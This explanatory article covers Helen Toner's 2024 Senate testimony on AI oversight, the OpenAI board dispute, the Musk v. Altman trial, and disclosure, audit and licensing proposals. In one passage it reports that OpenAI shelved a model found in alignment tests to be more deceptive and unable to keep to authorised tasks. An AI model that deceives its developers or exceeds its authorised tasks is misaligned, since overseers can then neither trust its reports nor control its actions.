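# Helen Toner's 2024 Senate testimony on AI companies and government oversight

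## The hearing and the OpenAI board dispute behind it

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 to November 2023. On 17 September 2024 she testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, at a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". She argued that Congress should not leave AI companies to police themselves. She told the senators that many of the people building advanced AI think it could be extremely dangerous, while investors and competitors push their companies to release products quickly. She proposed six measures, including disclosure rules and legal protection for employees who report dangers.

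Toner's testimony carried weight because she had tried to oversee an AI company from inside. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board, not its investors, and Toner was one of the four directors who used that control to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within five days, Altman was set to return and Toner to leave the board. In her *Written testimony* (2024), she wrote that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" and why policymakers had to step in.

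### The senators and their framework

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law handles legal questions about technology and social media, including online privacy. In 2024, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Both are former state attorneys general, and Blumenthal told the witnesses that he considered enforcement "absolutely key" to an AI law.

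This was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in the Congress of 2023–2024, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). Altman had testified at the first, in May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia testified that September. In his opening remarks (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024), Hawley said such executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", and he wanted the new panel to test their promises.

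The two senators had already announced an outline for a law on 8 September 2023. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, has five parts, of which licensing is the most demanding. Companies would have to register with a new independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models (the senators' example is GPT-4) or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit these companies.

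The liability part would let that body and private citizens sue AI companies over harms such as privacy breaches and civil rights violations. It would also make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Another part would restrict transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency rules would require developers to disclose essential information about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to watermark or otherwise label deepfakes as AI-generated. Consumers would be told when AI makes decisions about them and would have a right to human review.

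A year later the framework was still an outline. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. At Toner's hearing he said he hoped the text would be available "very, very shortly". The Section 230 provision had advanced furthest. The senators introduced it as a separate bill in June 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*. In September 2025 Hawley backed a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the energy secretary would use the programme's results to develop a permanent evaluation framework.

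### Toner and the OpenAI board

Toner had worked on AI policy for eight years when she testified, including time in San Francisco and Beijing. She was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before she settled in Washington in 2019. There she helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown research centre that studies how new technologies affect national security. She worked full-time at CSET while serving on the OpenAI board. She testified in a personal capacity.

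OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI, benefits all of humanity. Developing large models is expensive, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could accept investment. Two provisions protected the mission. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The subsidiary's operating agreement, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's later restructuring, also put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

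The nonprofit's board governed all of this. Microsoft had invested $1 billion at the start and more than $13 billion by 2024, yet it had no seat on the board, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out. Most of the directors were independent, and the independent ones held no equity in OpenAI. On paper, this was about as strong as internal control of a company gets, because people with no financial stake could dismiss the chief executive in the name of the public interest.

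Four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's ability to do its job. The directors gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported.

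OpenAI reversed the decision within a week. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but by Monday OpenAI had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Wednesday 22 November the company said that Altman would return, and DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he had Microsoft's support. OpenAI formally reinstated him on 29 November with a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* noted that only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had fired Altman.

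The episode only partly supports Toner's case against self-governance, in which a company sets, applies and judges its own safety rules and no outside body can enforce them. The board's stated complaint was about honesty, not a dangerous product, so the firing is not in itself evidence that OpenAI neglected safety. It is better evidence of how weak a board can be, because directors with full legal authority could not sustain their most important decision. If they were right about Altman's candour, they had also been supervising the company on information they could not trust, and more legal authority would not have fixed that.

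OpenAI restructured in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that a public benefit corporation must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders.

### AGI and the six measures

Toner began with artificial general intelligence (AGI) because she thought outsiders misjudged it more than anything else in the field. AGI means AI roughly as capable as a human across most tasks, though experts dispute the definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toner wrote that policymakers tend to hear talk of AGI as science fiction or marketing, while the scientists and engineers involved are entirely serious. In her written statement, she named seven companies with AGI as an explicit goal: OpenAI,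 Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, though she named only the first three aloud. Many people at these companies thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three.

She did not commit herself to any of those dates, and she did not think lawmakers needed a perfect definition. For her it was enough that companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human work, and that they seemed to be getting somewhere. Her six measures were meant to be useful whether AGI came soon or not:

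1. Congress should set transparency requirements, so that developers of high-stakes AI systems disclose such things as their training data, their test results and incidents in the real world.
2. Federal agencies should fund research into how to measure AI systems and how to make them safe.
3. The government should support third-party audits, for example by requiring them for some systems and licensing the auditors.
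4. Congress should strengthen whistleblower protections, so that employees of AI companies can raise safety concerns that existing law does not cover.
5. The government should build up its own technical expertise by simplifying federal hiring and funding the agencies that need it.
6. Congress should clarify liability, the rules that decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, so that developers and deployers have a reason to take care.

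She also asked Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could phase in as AI advances. She modelled this on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made such promises voluntarily. In this context, she commended Blumenthal and Hawley on their framework, though in measured terms. She proposed licensing only auditors and did not include the licensing of developers, which is the framework's centrepiece.

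Toner's written statement is fuller than what she said at the hearing and is the safer guide to her proposals. The main source for her answers to senators is the transcript Justin Hendrix published on Tech Policy Press the next day. Hendrix calls it "lightly edited", and it has obvious errors. Altman appears once as "San Altman", CSET as "cce", and OpenAI's model GPT-4o as "their 4.0 model". Attendees' accounts can also be wrong. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by an attendee, credits another witness with a comparison to credit card regulation that the transcript attributes to Toner.

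### The other witnesses

Toner had overseen an AI company as a board member, while the other three witnesses had worked at such companies as staff. William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, on a team that researched how humans can understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. In his *Written Testimony* (2024), Saunders asked for mandatory testing by outsiders before and after a product's release, with the results shared. He also wanted employees to have a clear point of contact for their concerns and legal protection when they use it. He attached an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. Its signatories called on the companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts.

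Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who had started Google's Ethical AI team, worked by 2024 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. She told the senators that developers have no mature science of how training data shapes a model's behaviour, and compared them to cooks who have no recipes and little idea what each ingredient does. Her *Written Testimony* (2024) prioritizes grants for research on this question and a requirement to document every stage of development, from data preparation to deployment. Companies could show the sensitive parts to accredited outsiders under a confidentiality agreement.

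David Evan Harris was the framework's strongest supporter. He had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent Meta from 2018 to 2023, and told the senators that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". He wanted them to license AI companies, hold them liable for their products, and make them embed hard-to-remove data that identifies content as AI-generated. He also warned that he had seen lobbyists in California persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, so that the bills no longer required anyone to do anything.

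Near the end, Blumenthal asked the panel to predict when AI would be as smart as people, and the answers differed sharply. Saunders, who had said in his opening statement that AGI was plausible in as little as three years, now estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He treated that possibility as a reason to prepare, though he thought a longer wait was more likely. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" and preferred that developers build task-specific models, whose behaviour is easier to analyse and control.

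Harris thought the date might not matter much. At conferences, he had found that researchers who feared AI could wipe out humanity wanted the same laws he did. Blumenthal agreed. Mitchell similarly wrote in testimony that the remedies for present harms and for long-term existential risk are "largely the same".

There is less agreement on which systems a law should cover. The framework's licensing rule applies to "sophisticated general-purpose" models. Mitchell calls "general purpose" a myth, or a way of being unclear, because people who use the phrase have not said which tasks they mean. Saunders wanted extra requirements to begin when testing shows a model has dangerous capabilities, but Toner had told the same committee that the science of measuring AI was "extremely immature". The transparency rules she proposed would apply to "high-stakes AI systems", a term she did not define.

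## Why Toner said company safeguards fail under commercial pressure

Toner based her case against self-governance mainly on incentives, without accusing AI companies of bad faith. Her written statement acknowledged that some were "trying hard to do the right thing", but she argued that even those companies have strong reasons to release products quickly and no agreed way to tell when a product is safe enough.

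### The argument

Toner began with the views of leading figures building AGI, whose remarks she collected in her written statement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". These are guesses, and Toner said she did not know how hard advanced AI would be to control. She found it "jarring" that companies could expect their technology to matter so much, yet treat the questions of how safe it must be and who decides so lightly.

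A sceptic could reply that executives exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Toner vouched for the researchers' sincerity, which outsiders cannot easily check, but the rest of her argument would still hold if some of them were exaggerating.

Toner next argued that nobody could yet measure the risk properly. Researchers had no agreed method for comparing models' capabilities, assessing their dangers, or telling how quickly the field was approaching AGI. The science of managing risk was no better. Companies dealt with problems as they arose, for example by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make chatbots less likely to say forbidden things. Toner called such methods "bandaids" and doubted they would keep working as systems became more capable.

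Developers can make models more capable without solving their safety problems. Toner cited Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), which observes that models predictably improve as companies spend more on them, even without targeted innovation, but that no technique reliably steers their behavior. A company can therefore plan and budget for more capable models, but not for solutions to safety problems that nobody understands.

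Competition then pushes companies to keep spending. They need billions of dollars for data centres, have to attract researchers who want to work where the most exciting research is happening, and want to reach the market before their rivals. Toner concluded that some companies set a launch date and then fit in what safety work they can before it, when a clear safety standard should determine the date. She asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

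William Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher on the panel, described the same sequence. In Hendrix's transcript, he says that OpenAI often chose a release date, began promising it to customers, and only then decided how much safety work to do, "subject to office politics". He also said that OpenAI resisted security measures that would slow its researchers down, and that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

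Commercial pressure also gives companies reasons to be careful. A dangerous product can ruin a company's reputation, and Toner told the senators that consumers distrust AI and are less willing to buy products that use it. However, a company bears only part of the harm from a serious accident, and it collects the revenue from an early launch straight away. Toner made a similar point when she said that companies making these trade-offs alone cannot "fully account for the interests of a broad public".

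### The claim that regulation is premature

AI companies often argue that it is too early to regulate because the science of making AI safe is too young. Toner replied that the companies build and deploy their systems anyway. At the hearing, she mockingly paraphrased them as saying that they do not know how their systems work or how to prevent massive harm, that profit and competition drive their decisions, and that they promise to be "extra, extra safe". She considered "wait and see" no longer an option because hundreds of millions of people were already using the products.

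This is a good answer to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to leave companies alone, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to write a rule. If no one can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, a law that bans models above some level of danger will be hard to apply, and companies may satisfy a poor test. Toner's proposals partly avoid this problem because several would help the government learn more before it imposes stricter rules. Saunders, who had a different worry about waiting, expected the worst decisions to come at the last minute, when a company had spent billions on a system with unresolved safety problems and did not know what the law would require.

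### Microsoft in India and the launch of GPT-4o

Toner's written statement names no incident to support her remark about fragile guardrails. When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples that the press had already reported.

One of Toner's examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to approve releases of products built on OpenAI's models. She said that in the board's early days, Microsoft was preparing a very important launch and released GPT-4 to "tens of thousands of users in India" without the board's approval. She gave no date, but the New York Times reported in June 2024 that the tests took place in 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023.

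Toner was an OpenAI director then. She relied on press reports at the hearing because she still had confidentiality obligations, but her answers to Hawley show that she had also dealt with the matter on the board. Earlier in 2024, she had said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. When Hawley asked about this, she said the Deployment Safety Board was one of the processes she meant.

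The release in India is clear evidence of a failed safeguard, because Microsoft went ahead without the required approval. To enforce the rule, OpenAI would have had to act against its largest investor, which was paying for much of its work. Toner did not claim that the release harmed anyone in India, and it reached few users compared with GPT-4's later audience.

Her other example was GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which OpenAI knew might upstage the launch. Toner said people inside OpenAI had raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments before the launch. She had left the board six months before the launch and was passing on what others had reported. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week.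 A company spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

The GPT-4o launch fits Toner's argument about launch dates more closely than the Indian release does, but it is harder to judge. An inspector could check whether Microsoft had obtained an approval, but would need a standard for adequate testing to decide whether a week was enough, and Toner's premise was that no such standard existed.

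### Hawley's questions

Hawley wanted to know whether Altman had misled the Senate. He read out Altman's earlier testimony that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in external experts for reviews and independent audits, and puts robust monitoring in place. He then asked Toner whether that was accurate in her experience.

Toner, who had more reason than anyone else on the panel to dispute Altman's word, conceded that his statement could accurately describe the company's activities. But she explained why it might not reassure anyone. A company can promise to test its products and still leave open how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives those people face. Altman's statement would be true whether the safety team helped design a product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before launch with instructions to make it as good as they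 could. Toner added that she was describing the industry in general, not any specific incident at OpenAI.

She also praised the idea behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary plan for handling dangerous capabilities, but noted reports that the company had since reassigned the expert it hired to run the Preparedness team. Staff at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules, saying things like "please help us slow down". A legal requirement would let them resist pressure that they could not resist on their own authority.

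Hawley finally asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said the answer depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses". She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were correct, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

By late 2026 there was better evidence on that condition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

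These are largely software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time is not dependable. The most extreme forecast Toner passed on to the senators, AGI within a year, did not come true, while the three-year forecast runs until September 2027. But progress has been fast enough that, by the condition she set, there is more reason for serious concern than when she testified. METR's remark that capabilities are becoming harder to measure also suggests her complaint about immature measurement still holds.

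### The safety teams and the Musk trial

Saunders told the senators that his former team at OpenAI, Superalignment, no longer existed, and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, had left for Anthropic. Blumenthal read out Leike's public statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for some time".

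OpenAI dissolved a second team later that year. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's AGI Readiness team, testified about this in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both her team and Superalignment, though Saunders's testimony shows that Superalignment no longer existed by September. OpenAI offered the staff a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue her work, and she left.

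Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival company xAI, had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich insiders. The trial mattered to Toner's argument because former insiders had to answer questions under oath about events she had only been able to outline to the Senate.

In a video deposition, Toner said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which quotes Business Insider at length, reports her saying that the board was worried more about Altman's leadership than about ChatGPT's safety, and that relationships with investors had "exacerbated" the problems.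 On this account, commercial pressure worsened a problem of trust, which is a weaker claim than that it caused the board to fire him.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the evidence closest to Toner's complaint about safety processes. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, recounts that Altman told Murati the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When lawyers asked Murati whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". Tasha McCauley, who had voted with Toner to remove Altman, also accused him of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

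In India, a commercial partner ignored the review process. If Murati is right, this episode adds to Toner's account because the chief executive gave a senior colleague false information about whether the process applied at all. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of events.

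The court never decided whether they had. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed (WMOT, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The three-year time limit (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026) barred his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

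The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of the witnesses' accusations nor confirms them. The witnesses testified under oath, which makes their testimony stronger evidence than an anonymous press report, but a competitor's lawyers chose much of it to win a lawsuit. Campbell was not wholly on Musk's side. She thought xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, and she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would otherwise collapse into Microsoft.

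Witnesses at the trial also disagreed about whether OpenAI needed so much money. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Campbell accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed large amounts of computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If Altman is right, an AI company cannot avoid investor pressure by being more virtuous, because it could not build advanced models without investors. That helps his defence of the restructuring, but it also supports Toner's premise that developing advanced AI exposes companies to this pressure.

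### The evidence in OpenAI's favour

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's firing, and the company published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not oblige them to.

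Toner's 2026 testimony is largely consistent with this, as is Murati's evidence. Murati said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person" and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews.

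In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies should not govern themselves. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who took over after Altman's firing, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept their predecessors' claims about OpenAI. They cited the WilmerHale review and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience deserves some weight, but it began after the events Toner and McCauley were describing, so Altman could have been candid with the new board and not with the old one.

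The best evidence against Toner's argument came in September 2026, when Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI did what Toner said companies should do, even though it was competing with Anthropic and Google.

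This case does not show that OpenAI would do the same again. The company wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, and it could have released the model anyway. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, the case counts against the claim that internal safeguards always give way to a launch date. It is compatible with Toner's more careful claim that they are fragile and that the public should not have to depend on them.

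### From one company to an industry

The two incidents Toner cited both involved OpenAI's models, and two incidents would not establish how often even OpenAI's safeguards fail. Reporters hear about launches that worry employees but seldom about reviews that go smoothly, so nobody outside the company knows how many smooth reviews there were.

The other witnesses gave some reason to think the problem was wider. Margaret Mitchell said that internal incentives pushed developers to launch quickly at Google and at other large companies where she had friends. She said employees who focus on safety are promoted more slowly because they cannot point to the bad headlines they prevented, so they are less likely to become the leaders who set a company's priorities.

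David Evan Harris said Facebook acted responsibly in 2018 when it reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms to make users' time there more worthwhile. TikTok then took market share, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted much the same kind of video to win it back. This is probably the clearest example in the hearing of competition undoing a voluntary restraint, although it concerns social media, not advanced AI models. As a counterexample, Harris said TikTok was hiring many of the people other companies had let go as they cut the teams that protect users from abuse.

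All four witnesses were also critics of the industry. Blumenthal remarked that each had left a company over its commitment to safety, and the panel included nobody who had stayed at a company and believed its safeguards worked. Their accounts make it plausible that the incentives Toner described operate across the industry, but they cannot show how often those incentives override safeguards. To estimate that, outsiders would need data on many releases at several companies, including when each company set the launch date, when it finished the safety tests, and how often a bad result changed the plan. Toner's proposed transparency requirements would provide some of this information.

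## Transparency requirements and third-party audits

Toner's first proposal was to legally require developers of "high-stakes" AI systems to disclose what they know about those systems. Her written statement lists seven kinds of information, including descriptions of the training data from which a model learns, capability tests, safety tests for harmful behaviour, risk management practices, and incidents that happen once people are using the system. The list also includes internal deployments, which are uses of a model inside the company. Outsiders easily overlook these because a company can use a model for its own coding and research for months before the public hears of it.

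The remaining item, a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI company might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, cite its tests, and explain why the testers would have found the ability if it existed. The company has to explain why its test results justify a release, rather than leave readers to work that out from a list, and critics can look for the weakest step in the argument.

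Toner did not name the agency that would receive this information or say how much of it the public would see. She said she wanted to shrink the "information gap" between the top companies and government so that lawmakers could notice changes in the technology and respond. The proposal would not let officials stop a launch, but if the filings showed a sharp rise in capabilities or a run of similar incidents, Congress could hold hearings, fund research or write a stricter rule.

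### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

Toner cited one concrete example, a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed six days before the hearing, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). She wanted Congress to write requirements of this kind into statute.

The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes how the proposal would have worked. Companies would have reported every quarter if they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 computational operations within the next six months, as would owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would reach the model threshold in about 12 days. The bureau would then have sent follow-up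 questions to those who reported.

A threshold like this is easy to apply, unlike Toner's term "high-stakes", which she left undefined. But it measures a project's size rather than its danger, and a company that trained more efficiently could build an equally capable model without reporting it. A plan to train a model also reveals little about how the company will test it, so much of the rule's value would have depended on the follow-up questions.

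Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. The rule carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. More than a year later, FR Tracker, a website that follows federal regulations, still listed the rule as a proposal. Toner's advice to use a statute looks sound in hindsight, since a president cannot repeal a law without Congress.

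### Licensing auditors or licensing developers

Because companies write their own disclosures, Toner wanted third-party audits, in which an outside body with access to confidential information checks a company's claims and practices. Without such audits, she wrote, lawmakers have to rely on what companies say about themselves. A new federal authority would license the auditors.

Toner described auditors as "a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency". A company has good reasons not to publish its model's inner workings or instructions for defeating its safeguards, and some of these details would be dangerous if made public. It could instead show them to a vetted auditor, who would tell outsiders whether the company was being truthful and responsible. She left open which systems would need an audit, who would choose and pay the auditor, and what would happen if a company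 failed.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would license AI developers. David Evan Harris, who supported this at the hearing, compared it to law and medicine, where people who violate their profession's code lose the right to practise. Under Toner's proposal, AI companies would not need permission to operate, and the authority she proposed could strike off careless auditors but not careless developers.

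Licensing developers is a stronger measure than auditing them, because the government could withhold permission before any harm occurred. But the government would have to know what a developer must do to deserve a licence, which is hard while the science of measuring AI is so young. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it claimed to have run, even if nobody agrees on what a good result would be. Audits are therefore a sensible first step, but a poor substitute for licensing if a company is honest about its risks and launches anyway. The two measures can be combined, as in the senators' framework, which includes audits of licensed companies.

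### A launch date fixed before the tests

Suppose a company announces on 1 April that it will launch a model on 1 June. Its safety team has planned six weeks of tests but receives the finished model only on 18 May. The team does what it can in two weeks, and the company launches on time.

A required filing that listed only the tests and the model's scores could be truthful without revealing that the company had put its launch schedule ahead of testing, much as Altman's assurance to the Senate about "extensive testing" could be true of a rushed launch. Officials would see the problem if the company also had to disclose its original test plan, when testing ended and when it set the launch date.

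An auditor with access to internal messages and staff could find out that the plan had shrunk from six weeks to two, who had agreed to the cut, and whether anyone had objected. But an auditor hired to check the reported scores might never open the messages, and one who arrived in July could only describe a launch that had already happened. It would also be hard for an auditor to judge whether two weeks had been enough. The same question was hard to answer from the reports about GPT-4o's hurried tests.

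### Measurement, expertise and the AI Safety Institute

Toner's proposals for research and government expertise are important for transparency requirements and audits. She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to support research into how deep learning works and how to measure it. Better tests would give auditors a standard to apply, and officials who understood the tests could spot a filing that didn't address the right question.

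Senator Dick Durbin doubted that the government could regulate an industry whose technical skill it could not match. In Hendrix's transcript, Margaret Mitchell replies that it could hire the right people, but that large companies offer "million dollar packages". Harris wanted higher federal pay. Toner thought Congress gave up too easily because it saw salaries as intractable. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found the hiring process impossible, and others who got in and had to use very old computers. Both problems would cost less to fix than salaries.

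The government already had one body for the job, the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it access to their models before and after release for research and testing. When Senator Alex Padilla asked Toner about the agreements, she said she was pleased but had not seen the details, and that success would depend on when the institute got access and to what. Padilla then asked how policymakers could recognise success. Toner said outsiders would find it hard to judge, since much of the testing would reasonably happen in private, and that Congress would have to ask the institute whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed.

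The institute survived the change of president, but its emphasis changed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let officials evaluate their models before release, with CAISI assessing risks such as cyberattacks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likened this review to the mandatory requirement he had revoked.

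Access has grown since Toner testified, but outsiders still have few ways to judge the results. In August, Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only a select group of companies would know how the government meant to vet models. By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A draft federal bill would make the centre harder to abolish by establishing it in law, but it would not make the centre much more independent, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes.

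Capacity also remains a limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a required check before release is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. It also suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories to cover. Toner had asked for both private auditors and more skilled officials but did not say who should do the testing.

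### Rules that tighten later

Beyond these measures, Toner asked Congress to prepare stronger oversight, which could arrive "perhaps quickly, perhaps slowly", depending on how AI developed. Her model for this was the if-then commitment. In a typical one, a company promises not to release a model without specified safeguards if tests show that the model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Toner's examples were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

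An if-then rule can appeal to legislators because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what should happen if it does. If the capability never appears, the rule imposes little burden. But the rule depends on a reliable test for the capability, and under a voluntary policy the company runs the test and can rewrite its own commitment. A law could set the threshold and the required safeguard, and have someone other than the company decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

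### California and New York

The states have gone furthest in requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These requirements cover a good part of Toner's list, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework.

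SB 53 partly replaces self-governance. Companies still write their own safety rules and can change them if they publish a justification, but an outside body can now enforce those rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy while letting companies design their own precautions. Toner had defended transparency for much the same reason.

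New York's RAISE Act is similar. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the two while they were still bills and found that both would require major developers to publish protocols covering risk assessment, mitigation and security. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an emerging consensus that companies should be required to implement and publish such frameworks, although the federal government had opposed state laws on frontier AI.

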